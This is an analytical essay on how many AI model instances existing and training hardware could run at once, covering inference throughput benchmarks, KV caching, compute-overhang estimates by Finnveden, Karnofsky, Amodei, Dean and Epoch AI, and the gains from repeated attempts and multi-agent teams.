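SemiAnalysis' own measurements of GB200s from April 2026 suggest a lower number. The peak of 12,587 tokens per second per chip appears to include both input and output. With eight input tokens for every output token, that works out to about 1,400 output tokens per second per chip, or 100,000 for 72 chips, a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate. The tests did not use speculative decoding, which would narrow the gap, but Epoch AI's estimate would still be at least twice as high.

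Later results conflict. A SemiAnalysis comparison that pools Kimi K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7 lists 8,980 tokens per second per GB200 when each user gets 64 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K2.6*, with results up to August 2026, lists only 4,594 when each user gets 50, although throughput per GPU should be higher at that slower speed. The chips are the same, so the difference must come mainly from the software and settings. Epoch AI's 400,000 is best read as what a well-tuned rack might reach, and actual output in late 2025 was probably lower.

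Users who want faster answers take up far more of the hardware. In the pooled comparison, a GB200 produces 8,980 tokens per second in total when each user receives 64 per second, 1,545 when each receives 103, and 733 when each receives 141. Slightly more than doubling each user's speed, from 64 to 141, therefore cuts the chip's output by over nine-tenths, because only small batches run that fast and each fetch of the weights then serves few users.

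### Simultaneous instances on the newest chips

By the end of 2025, Nvidia had sold about 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 racks of the GB300, a newer version with 50% more calculation speed and more memory but the same bandwidth. These racks contained about 3.4 million chips. Epoch AI estimates how many output tokens they could produce if all of them ran Kimi K2.6. The last column divides that estimate by 35 tokens per second to get the number of instances that could write at once, a calculation that is not in Epoch AI's article.

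| Input per request | Output tokens per second | Simultaneous instances at 35 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | About 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | About 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | About 14 million |

All three rows assume answers of 1,000 tokens. The first corresponds roughly to a chat with a short document, the second to an average request from a coding agent, and the third to an agent some way into a long task. When the input is 16 times as long, the hardware can run only one-fortieth as many instances. Input length is the largest factor in this table, so an estimate of how many copies of a model the world could run is incomplete unless it states how much text each copy is working on.

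The table also counts only instances that are generating text. A conversation uses no computation while the user reads an answer or types the next question, so the same hardware can support more open conversations than the table shows.

The estimate covers one model, and the leading closed models may well be larger. Epoch AI infers from prices and guesses about profit margins that Kimi K2.6 is significantly smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and probably larger than GPT-5.4 mini. The same chips could run fewer instances of a larger model and more of a smaller one. The calculation also assigns every rack to inference, but developers use some for training.

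In the other direction, the table covers only the GB200 and GB300, which made up about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, measured in FLOP/s. Multiplying its figures by two and a half to include the rest would overstate the total. SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6* reports that an H200, from Nvidia's previous generation, peaks at about 1,170 tokens per second on this model, against 3,900 for a B200. At that peak, each H200 user gets only about 17 tokens per second, half of Epoch AI's minimum. Older chips would do better with smaller models.

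### Agents that keep their context

Epoch AI treats each request as new, so the chips have to process all of its input. But each call an agent makes to the model contains the entire history plus a little new text, such as the result of a test that a coding agent has just run. If the KV cache from the previous call is still available, prefill only has to process the new text.

vLLM (2026), an open-source project that develops serving software, gives figures for real coding sessions that SemiAnalysis recorded. The median session has 43 turns. The median request has 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens, and the cache can supply over 96 per cent of the input. At that rate, a request of median length brings fewer than 6,000 tokens that need processing (arithmetic). Epoch AI's 128,000-token row charges for all of them, and so probably understates how many agents the chips could run.

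Caching saves calculation but uses memory, because the cache has to stay somewhere while the agent waits for its test to finish. Quilici and colleagues compared B200 and B300 chips running DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters. The B300 has 50 per cent more memory, but its servers held almost twice as much cache, about 43 million tokens compared with 22 million. This is probably because the weights take the same space on both chips, so all the extra memory can go to caches. With 384 agents at work, the B300 servers had room for about 112,000 tokens per agent (43 million divided by 384) and supplied 91 per cent of the input from their own memory. The B200 servers supplied 73 per cent, even with about half as many agents.

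When the chips' memory is full, the software can move a cache to the server's ordinary memory, which is larger but slower, or delete it and repeat the prefill later. For DeepSeek V4, Quilici and colleagues report that moving the cache gave 82 per cent more output than recomputing it. An idle agent can therefore still take memory from the others, or the time needed to restore its cache.

The number of sessions a chip can run at once varies widely between models. vLLM reports 256 simultaneous sessions on 12 GB300s for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 48 on 16 GB300s for Moonshot's Kimi K3, with most users getting more than 50 tokens per second in both cases. DeepSeek therefore runs about 21 sessions per chip and Kimi K3 runs three, a sevenfold difference, although Kimi K3 has less than twice as many parameters. How a model stores its context and how well the software suits it can matter more than its size.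 Scaling these rates to 72 chips would give about 1,500 sessions for DeepSeek and 220 for Kimi K3, compared with roughly 300 instances per rack in Epoch AI's longest case.

The number of sessions doesn't always match the number of running instances. Agents often start subagents, each with its own context, and SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* notes that 50 sessions can therefore have more than 50 requests running at once. A session can also have no requests running while it waits for a tool.

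With shorter contexts, a second benchmark comes close to Epoch AI's estimate. Nvidia reports that a GB300 chip supported 57.5 agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro at 30 tokens per second, with requests averaging about 27,000 tokens. At that rate, a rack would support about 4,100 agents, compared with about 3,600 in Epoch AI's 25,000-token case (arithmetic). The agreement is partly luck, since the models differ and these agents reuse their caches and pause for tools. Nvidia was also reporting on its own product, and the speed targets in its article differ from those on the page of Artificial Analysis, which runs the benchmark. In the same article, Nvidia reports 1.4 agents per chip for the older H200, about one-fortieth as many as for the GB300.

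Better software can get more output from the same chips. For its *Kimi-K2.5 Feature-Stack Benchmark*, Nvidia ran coding sessions with contexts of about 200,000 tokens on 24 GB200s. It then added speculative decoding and changed how the software routed requests, stored caches and divided work between chips. Output per chip roughly tripled, and each user also got answers faster.

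## How many instances the available compute could run

After training a model, a developer still has the thousands of chips it used and could run many instances of the model on them at once. Published estimates range from hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions of instances. They are calculated in much the same way and differ mostly in their inputs.

### From training speed to a number of instances

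Take a dense model, which uses all of its parameters for every token, and call the number of parameters N. Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP, and training on one takes about 6N FLOP: 2N for the prediction and 4N for working out how to change each weight. Training on D tokens therefore takes 6ND FLOP. If the run lasts T seconds, the cluster works at

6ND / T FLOP/s.

If the cluster then generates text at the same speed, it produces

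(6ND / T) / 2N = 3D / T tokens per second.

The number of instances a developer could run on the chips it used for training doesn't depend on the model's size. A model with twice as many parameters takes twice as much compute to run, but training it on the same data in the same time also takes twice as many chips.

If a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the same cluster can generate about 5.2 million tokens per second. That is enough to run about 130,000 instances at 40 tokens per second each.

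The number of instances rises with the amount of training data and falls with the length of the training run. A cluster twice as large would finish in 50 days and could run 260,000 instances of the same model. Developers have often trained larger models on more data, and a rule of thumb named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. Under that rule, a model with ten times the parameters takes a hundred times as much compute to train but only ten times as much to run. A cluster that could train the larger model in the same time could therefore run ten times as many instances of it.

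The formula also requires equal utilization, which means the chips reach the same fraction of their peak speed in both jobs. They usually don't, because chips generating text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) assumes 40 per cent utilization for training and 10 per cent for serving OpenAI's customers in 2024. Those figures reduce the 130,000 instances to about 33,000. Developers recover part of the loss by running the finished model with less precise numbers, which chips process faster.

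### The compute overhang

Some writers on AI risk use the term "compute overhang" for a situation in which enough hardware to run many copies of a powerful AI system already exists by the time somebody develops the software. Those copies could then be running within days of the end of training, instead of being added gradually as factories produce more chips.

A developer that rents its chips may have spent its whole budget by the time training ends. It could probably raise as much again, since investors who paid for a speculative training run have even more reason to pay for running a model that works. But it would have other uses for the chips, such as serving customers and training the next model. Dean expects the leading developer to use only 6 per cent of its compute to run AI researchers in 2027, because running more of them would leave too little for their experiments. However, if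 the model could do any job that people do remotely, the developer could outbid most other customers for cloud computing and run more instances outside its own cluster.

For example, one H100 can generate roughly 2,000 tokens per second with a model the size of Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters. Meta's cluster had about 24,000 H100s, so it could run about 1.2 million instances at 40 tokens per second each.

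This is nine times the earlier result, although Llama 3 was also trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The difference comes from the length of the run. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 24,000 H100s would need only about eight days to train a 70-billion-parameter model on that much text. A model trained for 100 days on the same cluster and data would be about 13 times as large, and the cluster could run correspondingly fewer instances of it. The figure of a million instances therefore applies to a fairly small model on a large cluster.

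The word "instance" also causes confusion. According to Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many*, developers commonly train leading models on tens of thousands of GPUs, while each instance needs only a few dozen. The GPUs used to train a model could therefore run roughly a thousand instances of it. "Instance" here seems to mean a loaded copy of the weights, which can serve hundreds or thousands of users at once.

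### What drives the published estimates

Finnveden (2023) applied the argument to the world's hardware in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs*. He put the stock of GPUs and similar chips at 4 × 10²¹ FLOP/s and assumed that a quarter of it would train one model for a year. With 20 training tokens per parameter and chips running at half their peak speed, the model would have about 11 trillion parameters and train on 220 trillion tokens. The chips used for training could then generate about 23 million tokens per second, enough for roughly 500,000 instances at 50 tokens per second each.

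Finnveden offers this as a rough lower bound on what the world could run. By the formula, a larger training run would imply more tokens per second. A smaller one would produce a model that needs less compute to run, and would leave most of the world's chips free to run it. The bound depends on models continuing to need so much training data. If a developer could train an equally large model on a tenth of the tokens, a run of the same length would need only a tenth of the chips, and those chips could run only a tenth as many instances. Finnveden also grants that many of the world's GPUs lack the memory for such a large model.

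Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* gives a much higher estimate. He assumed that the first AI system able to do any remote worker's job would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run. The compute used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is equivalent to running several hundred million copies for a year each.

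If training takes much less compute than Karnofsky assumed, the developer will need far less hardware, and the initial population will be smaller. If his system were a language model that writes 40 tokens per second at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, it would have 1.25 trillion parameters. Using 10³⁰ FLOP to train it would then require about 130,000 trillion tokens, nearly 9,000 times as many as Llama 3 was trained on. Karnofsky was not committed to a model that learns from text in this way, since he took his figures from a report whose estimates of training compute were based partly on comparison with the brain.

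In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that the resources used to train a powerful model could run millions of instances of it at 10 to 100 times human speed, on clusters of the size expected by about 2027. He gives no full derivation. If human speed is about 8 tokens per second, a million instances at ten times that speed would generate 80 million tokens per second. By the formula, a cluster with that output could train the model on roughly 230 trillion tokens in 100 days, close to Finnveden's figure.

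Dean wrote his forecast as a supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research by the end of 2027. He bases his estimate of the number of instances on memory instead of training cost. He assumes the developer uses a chip that did not exist when he wrote, with 17.8 TB of memory and 720 TB/s of bandwidth. A model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 TB at half a byte per parameter. Dean leaves 11 TB for KV caches, which he estimates is enough for 440 instances with 20,000 tokens of text each. A thousand such chips could therefore run 440,000 instances at 45 tokens per second each.

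The developer could also spread each copy of the weights over ten chips and run only ten instances per copy. The thousand chips would then run 1,000 instances, each at 1,350 tokens per second. That is 30 times as fast per instance, but total output would fall by 93 per cent. An estimate of the number of instances is therefore of little use unless it also gives their speed.

Dean's summary gives about 1 million copies by the end of 2027, each running at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words per second. His tables give 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second for the last quarter of that year. At three-quarters of a word per token, total output is about 2.6 times higher in the summary than in the tables. A tradeoff between the number of copies and their speed cannot explain the difference, because both are higher in the summary. The difference may be partly because the tables give averages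 for the whole quarter. Both sets of figures depend on the new chip and on better algorithms, which would shrink the model from 10 trillion to 2 trillion parameters within the year while making it far more capable.

The table converts the estimates to a common speed where the source gives one.

| Estimate | Hardware | Number and speed | Number at 40 tokens per second | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
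| Example above | Cluster that trains on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days | 130,000 at 40 tokens per second | 130,000 | Length of the training run |
| Llama 3 70B | 24,000 H100s | 1.2 million at 40 tokens per second | 1.2 million | Small model on a large cluster |
| Finnveden | A quarter of the world's chips in 2023 | About 500,000 at 50 tokens per second | About 575,000 | 20 training tokens per parameter |
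| Karnofsky | 10³⁰ FLOP spread over a year | Several hundred million | No speed given | Very expensive training |
| Dean's tables | 6 per cent of one developer's compute in late 2027 | 600,000 at 430 tokens per second | About 6.5 million | New chips and shrinking models |

### Whether memory sets the limit

The Llama calculation and the 3D/T formula leave out the memory each instance needs for its KV cache. Critics of the overhang argument consider this the real limit, and expect it to become tighter if capable AI needs much larger models. Suppose a model had 100 trillion parameters at one byte each, and each instance's cache was 1 per cent of the size of the weights. A million instances would then need a million terabytes for their caches, which is more memory than 10 million H100s have.

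Defenders of the argument reply that prices indicate how much memory limits raise providers' costs in practice. If generating text left nearly all of a chip's computing capacity idle, providers would have to charge far more for output tokens than for input tokens, which the chip can process in parallel. In 2024 OpenAI charged about three times as much for output as for input, and Anthropic about five times. This suggested that chips were perhaps three to ten times less efficient at generating text than at processing input, which would reduce the number of instances without making it small.

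Those prices were averages over all customers, though, many of whom send short requests that need little cache. The gap could be much wider for an agent that fills its whole context. If caches take up so much memory that a chip can serve only ten requests at once, the chip might use 1 per cent of its calculating capacity while writing output, compared with perhaps 30 per cent while reading input. An output token would then cost 30 times as much as an input token.

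Epoch AI's later estimates for Kimi K2.6 support both sides, depending on the kind of work. For short conversations, caches leave most of a rack's memory free, and the formula is a reasonable guide once adjusted for utilization. For agents with long histories, its result can be too high by a large factor.

### Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy 7 million "digital workers" on tasks that its models could already do, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It divided the number of tokens that OpenAI's models generate in a day by the number equivalent to a day of human work.

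Epoch AI estimated daily output in two ways. For the first, it estimated from press reports that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44 per cent of them, or 480,000, to run models for users and customers. At between 5 and 30 per cent utilization, these chips could do about 10²⁵ FLOP a day. Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 uses between 50 billion and 300 billion parameters for each token, which takes 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP. The chips could therefore generate roughly 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

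The second method starts from usage. ChatGPT probably sent around 4 billion messages a day by September 2025. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter more for API customers, this comes to 20 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day, or about 220 million per second.

As a check, Epoch AI cites Google's report that its models processed 980 trillion tokens a month, which Epoch converts to about 35 trillion a day. The check is weak because that total would include what users sent as well as what the models wrote, but it suggests that 19 trillion is not wildly wrong.

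It is harder to estimate how many tokens a human worker produces. Epoch AI first assumed that people think at 380 words per minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers, but this treats a token from GPT-5 as equal in value to a token of human thought.

Epoch AI therefore also used tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Most of the tasks involve software, and METR records how long skilled people take to do each one. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that took a person an hour. That is 800,000 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day, which gives an estimate of between 2.4 million and 24 million digital workers.

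Epoch AI combined the two approaches to get a median estimate of 7 million. This is close to the middle of the METR range on a logarithmic scale and less than a tenth of the 80 million from thinking speed, so the median depends mostly on the correction from METR's tasks, which cover a single kind of work. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 can translate a text with far fewer tokens than a person would need at human thinking speed. Other tasks may need many more tokens than METR's did, and GPT-5 will fail at some of them however many it uses.

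### Counting by the brain's calculation

An older method divides the available compute by an estimate of the human brain's compute. Epoch AI uses 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, or 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP a day would then equal the compute of about 100,000 human brains.

Epoch AI describes the brain-based figure of 100,000 people as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but it is only 70 times smaller. Part of that gap arises because the token method compares chips that run for 24 hours a day with people who work for eight, while the brain calculation counts 24 hours for both. If both methods count eight hours of human work, the brain-based figure rises to about 350,000 people, one-twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate.

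The remaining gap exists because GPT-5 needs much less computation per token than the brain estimate implies. On Epoch AI's assumptions, a model generating text at human thinking speed, about 8 tokens per second, would need about 0.8 to 5 trillion FLOP/s. That is 200 to 1,200 times less than the brain estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. GPT-5 uses more tokens than a person would, which offsets part of this advantage.

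The brain figure is very uncertain. Karnofsky used 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for a system with human-level abilities, and that change alone would raise the count tenfold. The brain method makes most sense for a future system that can do everything a person can and might need as much computation as a brain. The token method is more informative about existing models, but only on tasks they can already do.

### Why an instance is not a worker

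An instance that writes 40 tokens per second all day produces about 3.5 million tokens. This equals the work of 14 people when measured by human thinking speed, or between 0.4 and 4 people when measured by METR's tasks. The 130,000 instances in the first example could therefore do the work of about 56,000 to nearly 1.9 million workers, before allowing for idle time or lower utilization.

These conversions also apply only to separate tasks, whereas a job combines many. If a model can do nine-tenths of an accountant's work, somebody still has to do the remaining tenth, and adding instances doesn't change that. Epoch AI says that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million people. For the tasks GPT-5 can do, cost is a clearer guide to its appeal to employers. Epoch AI estimates that an hour's debugging by a software engineer costs $50 to $100, compared with $1 to $10 for GPT-5.

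Several instances may also work on one problem, by dividing it up or by producing many solutions from which another instance picks the best. A thousand instances working this way might do the work of one very good researcher. Finnveden expects something like this. He argues that the world's chips will be able to generate many more tokens per second than there are human AI researchers. If so, when AI systems first contribute more to AI research than people do, the average token will be worth less than a second of a researcher's thought.

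### Reasoning models and reinforcement learning

Since late 2024, developers have put more effort into reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. They train these models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, software scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely.

Reinforcement learning makes training more expensive without making the model larger. Suppose that the model generates R tokens during its attempts and the developer trains on a fraction f of them. Generating the attempts takes 2NR FLOP, and training on the chosen ones takes another 6NfR. Adding both to the cost of ordinary training gives a cluster that can generate

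(3D + R + 3fR) / T tokens per second.

A cluster that finishes 15 trillion tokens of ordinary training and another 15 trillion of attempts in 100 days, with f equal to one-third, can run about 217,000 instances instead of 130,000. The effect could be larger in practice, because generating attempts uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training does, so the developer needs more chips to finish on time. Dean expected reinforcement learning and other post-training to take 60 per cent of the leading developer's training compute in 2026 and at least 90 per cent in 2027.

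Finnveden's formula allows for a similar effect. If a model can learn a skill only by attempting tasks that take an hour, each lesson uses thousands of tokens instead of one. In that case, he estimates that the cluster used to train a 100-trillion-parameter model over three months could process about a trillion tokens per second.

However, a reasoning model also uses many more tokens on each task, so the same number of instances completes fewer tasks. At Epoch AI's figure for human thinking speed, a person gets through about 30,000 tokens in an hour, while GPT-5 needed between three and 33 times as many for an hour's worth of METR's tasks. OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 75.7 per cent on a set of ARC-AGI puzzles in one setting and 87.5 per cent in another that used about 170 times as many tokens. If every task needed 170 times as many tokens, 130,000 instances would complete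 only as many tasks as fewer than 800 did before.

Developers can often get a better result either by training a better model or by letting an existing one work for longer, which weakens the claim that a large population of instances will appear suddenly. The first system that can do a particular job may need an enormous number of tokens to do it, so a developer could run only a few instances. The number would then grow over months or years as later models needed fewer tokens. A comment on Finnveden's post points to Epoch AI's finding that developers do best to use similar amounts of compute for training and for running models, if they can trade one off against the other. A developer that follows this rule already has about as much compute for running models as for training them, so moving the training chips over would only roughly double its capacity.

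### An estimate from 2026 figures

Figures from 2026 allow a rough update to the 7 million figure. SemiAnalysis has published examples of its analysts using Claude Opus 4.7 to build financial models, turn spreadsheets into dashboards and examine company earnings. On one reading of these examples, such work uses roughly 7 million to 30 million tokens for what would take a person eight hours. That is more than GPT-5 used on METR's tasks, but it includes the text that the model rereads at each step. Most of the tokens are read from a cache, so the average price is only about $1 per million, or $7 to $30 for the day's work.

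Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6 imply that all the GB200 and GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025 could answer about 500,000 requests per second, each with 128,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. That is about 5.6 quadrillion input and output tokens a day. If Kimi could do the analysts' work with as many tokens as Claude used, the racks could complete 190 million to 800 million analyst workdays every day. For comparison, Karnofsky puts the world's working-age population at about 5 billion.

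The increase over 7 million comes mostly from counting more hardware. The racks have roughly 18 times the computing capacity that Epoch AI assigned to OpenAI's users in 2025, and Kimi probably needs less computation per token than GPT-5. The estimate also assumes that every rack does this one job and that a smaller model could do it as well. Reusing caches would raise the estimate, while the lower speeds SemiAnalysis measured would reduce it. Analysts' work may also be unusually easy to divide into steps and check. If other office work needed 100 million tokens per workday, the same racks could complete about 56 million workdays of it each day.

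## What additional instances add to what AI can do

When a thousand customers each send a separate request, a thousand instances do a thousand times as much work as one. When they work on the same task, the gain depends on whether each instance attempts the whole task, so that only one has to succeed, or takes a part of it.

### Many attempts at one task

If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that it fails k times in a row is (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

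1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p at 2 per cent, 100 attempts succeed 87 per cent of the time.

That holds for a single problem, but benchmarks report an average over many problems, which can mislead about how much repeated attempts help. If a model has a 2 per cent chance on every problem in a set, 100 attempts at each will solve about 87 per cent of them. If it has a 4 per cent chance on half the problems and no chance on the rest, the average for one attempt is still 2 per cent, but 100 attempts will solve only about 49 per cent of the set, and further attempts cannot raise that above 50 per cent.

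Real problem sets look more like the second case. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had Google's small Gemma-2B model attempt competitive programming problems up to 10,000 times each. It solved 0.02 per cent of them with one attempt and 7.1 per cent with 10,000. If the problems had been equally hard, it would have solved about 86 per cent. A larger model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, fixed 15.9 per cent of a set of real software faults with one attempt and 56 per cent with 250, without being retrained. The best system at the time fixed 43 per cent with one attempt. If the faults had been equally hard, DeepSeek's model would have fixed practically all of them within 250 attempts.

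Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out why the average improves so slowly. They looked at 128 mathematics problems and found that on each one, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. Averaged over all the problems, it fell only as a power of k, because a few very hard problems remained unsolved long after the others. In a simple case, where the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is

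∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ dp = 1 / (k + 1).

Nine attempts at each problem leave a tenth of the problems unsolved, 99 leave a hundredth and 999 leave a thousandth. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives a more general rule, in which the share left unsolved is proportional to k^(−α), where k is the number of attempts and α depends on how many problems have almost no chance of being solved on any one attempt. If α is 0.3, halving the failures takes about ten times as many attempts.

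Instances of the same model share its blind spots, which in the formula are problems with p near zero. Brown and colleagues gave every attempt the same prompt and relied on the random choice of tokens for variety. They suggest that varying the attempts more deliberately would help.

It is also hard to predict whether more attempts will help. A model with a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails 100 times in a row 37 per cent of the time, so 100 failures don't show that the problem is out of reach. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore estimate how success rates are distributed across the whole set of problems and extrapolate from that. On artificial data, where they knew the true exponent, this reduced the error in their estimate about tenfold. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) also forecasts the effect of more attempts, and checks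 its predictions against 10,000 real attempts per problem.

### Recognising the right answer

All these results count a problem as solved if any attempt is right, but someone still has to find the right one. Software can do this for programs by running tests and for formal proofs by checking each step. For most other work it can't, and most of the gain disappears.

Brown and colleagues had Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct attempt mathematical word problems repeatedly. As the number of attempts per problem rose from 100 to 10,000, the share of problems with at least one right answer rose from 82.9 to 98.44 per cent. When they selected an answer automatically, either by taking the most common one or by having a second model score them, the largest improvement over the same range was from 40.50 to 41.41 per cent. Taking the most common answer rarely finds a right answer that turns up once in a thousand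 attempts, because some wrong answer will nearly always be more common.

An imperfect check also limits how many attempts are worth making. Suppose a test accepts every right answer and 5 per cent of wrong ones, and the model is right 1 per cent of the time. Out of 1,000 attempts, 10 are right and about 50 wrong ones also pass, so only about one accepted answer in six is correct. More attempts don't change that proportion, and the check has to be more reliable when right answers are rarer. If the model cannot solve a problem, there is a 99.4 per cent chance that at least one wrong answer passes in 100 attempts.

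Even software tests can be unreliable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3 per cent of the problems in their set of software faults had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same solution. In the programming competition set, 35 of the 122 problems they could examine had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct.

### Dividing one task among many instances

Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, gives the most that a team can gain by dividing a task. If a fraction f of the work can be split among n workers and the rest has to happen in sequence, the work goes faster by a factor of

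S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

A market study might take one agent 100 hours, including 90 hours of research that could be split among agents and 10 hours of planning and writing that one agent must do alone. Ten agents would finish in 19 hours, 5.3 times as fast as one. A hundred would finish in 10.9 hours, 9.2 times as fast, but adding more could never bring the time below 10 hours.

The same arithmetic applies to the work people keep for themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as The Decoder reports, describes one future in which a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. For the larger figure, each person has to produce a thousand times as much, so at most a thousandth of the original work could still need a person, or 2.4 minutes of each 40-hour week. Some steps also take a fixed amount of time no matter who performs them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic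 says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic grants that even AI that improves itself could not quickly learn what a drug does over decades of use.

Amdahl's law overestimates the speedup from adding agents because it ignores the overhead of splitting the work. Agents have to explain their results to one another, and they use tokens both to write each message and to read it. If every agent communicates with every other, ten agents form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950.

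### One agent compared with a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with teams under controlled conditions. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, which gave 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. Besides the single agent there were four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers without comparing them.
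- In a centralised team, one agent hands out the parts and checks what comes back.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate as equals.
- A hybrid team has a leader but also lets members talk to each other.

All arrangements had the same tools and prompts and roughly the same total budget, so each agent in a team had a smaller budget than an agent working alone.

| Task | Success rate of a single agent | Relative change with a team, worst to best |
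|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% to +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% to +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% to +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% to +2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −15% to −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% to −39% |

Working as a team lowered the success rate by 0.3 per cent on average, but the effect varied by task. In the financial tasks, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations, and the leader then combined their findings. A single agent had to search the sources one at a time, and its research was shallow and too narrow. The Minecraft tasks offered no comparable way to divide the work. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks and crafted the wall in three turns. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory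 that all of them could already see, and a third to do the crafting.

Teams also averaged 11 to 44 turns per task, compared with seven for a single agent. With a fixed budget, that left less of the budget for the work itself.

Kim and colleagues propose a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. Their own office tasks are an exception, since a single agent solved 62.9 per cent of them and the debating team still did slightly better. The results for software and command-line tasks are weak evidence either way, because they rest on 20 tasks each, with a margin of error of around 20 percentage points for each model and arrangement.

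Because the budgets were equal, these results show whether a given amount of compute does more in one agent or in several. Somebody with idle chips faces a different choice, because extra agents would add compute, and a team that loses on an equal compute budget might still win with five times as much. Kim and colleagues also varied team size from one to nine agents. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, performance peaked at seven agents. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, debating teams peaked earlier. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in building applications, the tokens used per agent were lowest with about eight agents, while the total kept rising. These token counts don't measure whether the applications were any better.

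### Training compute against compute per answer

A developer can train a better model instead of paying for repeated attempts or longer reasoning. *Trading off compute in training and inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, 2023), a report for Epoch AI, estimates how far training compute and inference compute could replace each other at equal performance for models of GPT-4's generation.

| Kind of task | Compute per answer | Training compute |
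|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks | 10 to 100 times more | About 10 times less |
| Tasks with sequential reasoning or separable parts | 100 to 1,000 times more | About 100 times less |
| Tasks with cheap checks and many cheap attempts | 100,000 to 1 million times more | 1,000 to 10,000 times less |
| Most tasks, in the other direction | About 10 times less | 10 to 100 times more |

They had seen the third pattern only in programming and formal mathematics.

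Suppose a developer could reach the same quality either by training a new model with ten times the compute or by using 30 times as much compute on each answer. Which option takes less compute overall depends on how many answers the developer expects to supply. Under the Chinchilla rule, the new model would have about 3.2 times as many parameters and take about 3.2 times as much compute to run. Let C be the compute used to train the existing model and I the compute that model would need to supply all the answers in the ordinary way. Training and running the new model takes 10C + 3.2I in total. Keeping the old one takes C + 30I, which is less only if I is below about a third of C. A popular service soon passes that point, whereas a laboratory working on a few hard problems may never reach it.

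These ranges predate reasoning models, which take more compute to train and to produce each answer, so the 2023 exchange rates no longer apply as stated. Later measurements vary a good deal by task. Brown and colleagues compared Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters at equal inference compute. Many attempts by the small model found more right answers on three sets of mathematics problems, assuming a perfect way to check them, but fewer attempts by the large model were almost always better on competitive programming. OpenAI's o3 gained about 12 percentage points on ARC-AGI puzzles by using 170 times as many tokens, a poor return compared with the 2023 table.

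Better training can also make further attempts more productive. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) studies a simplified mathematical model in which training brings predictions closer to the right answer, so each attempt is more likely to succeed. Like most theory on repeated attempts, it assumes a perfect way to check answers. If real models behave similarly, a developer with a weak model can't fully match a better-trained one by running the weak model more often.

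Extra attempts, like longer reasoning, use compute that could run other instances. A cluster that makes a hundred attempts at each task can work on only a hundredth as many tasks. In practice the loss is somewhat smaller, because attempts at the same problem start with the same prompt, which the chips can process once and store in a shared KV cache. Villalobos and Atkinson expected developers to sell economical versions of their models widely and keep more expensive, more capable versions for themselves or a few customers. Even if a model's weights are free to download, an ability that takes a thousand attempts per answer is as scarce as the chips needed to run them.

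### Passing on what one instance learns

A developer could train a model on what one instance discovered and load the new weights into every instance, whereas people have to teach each colleague separately. Writers on AI disagree about how well this would work when thousands of instances are learning different things.

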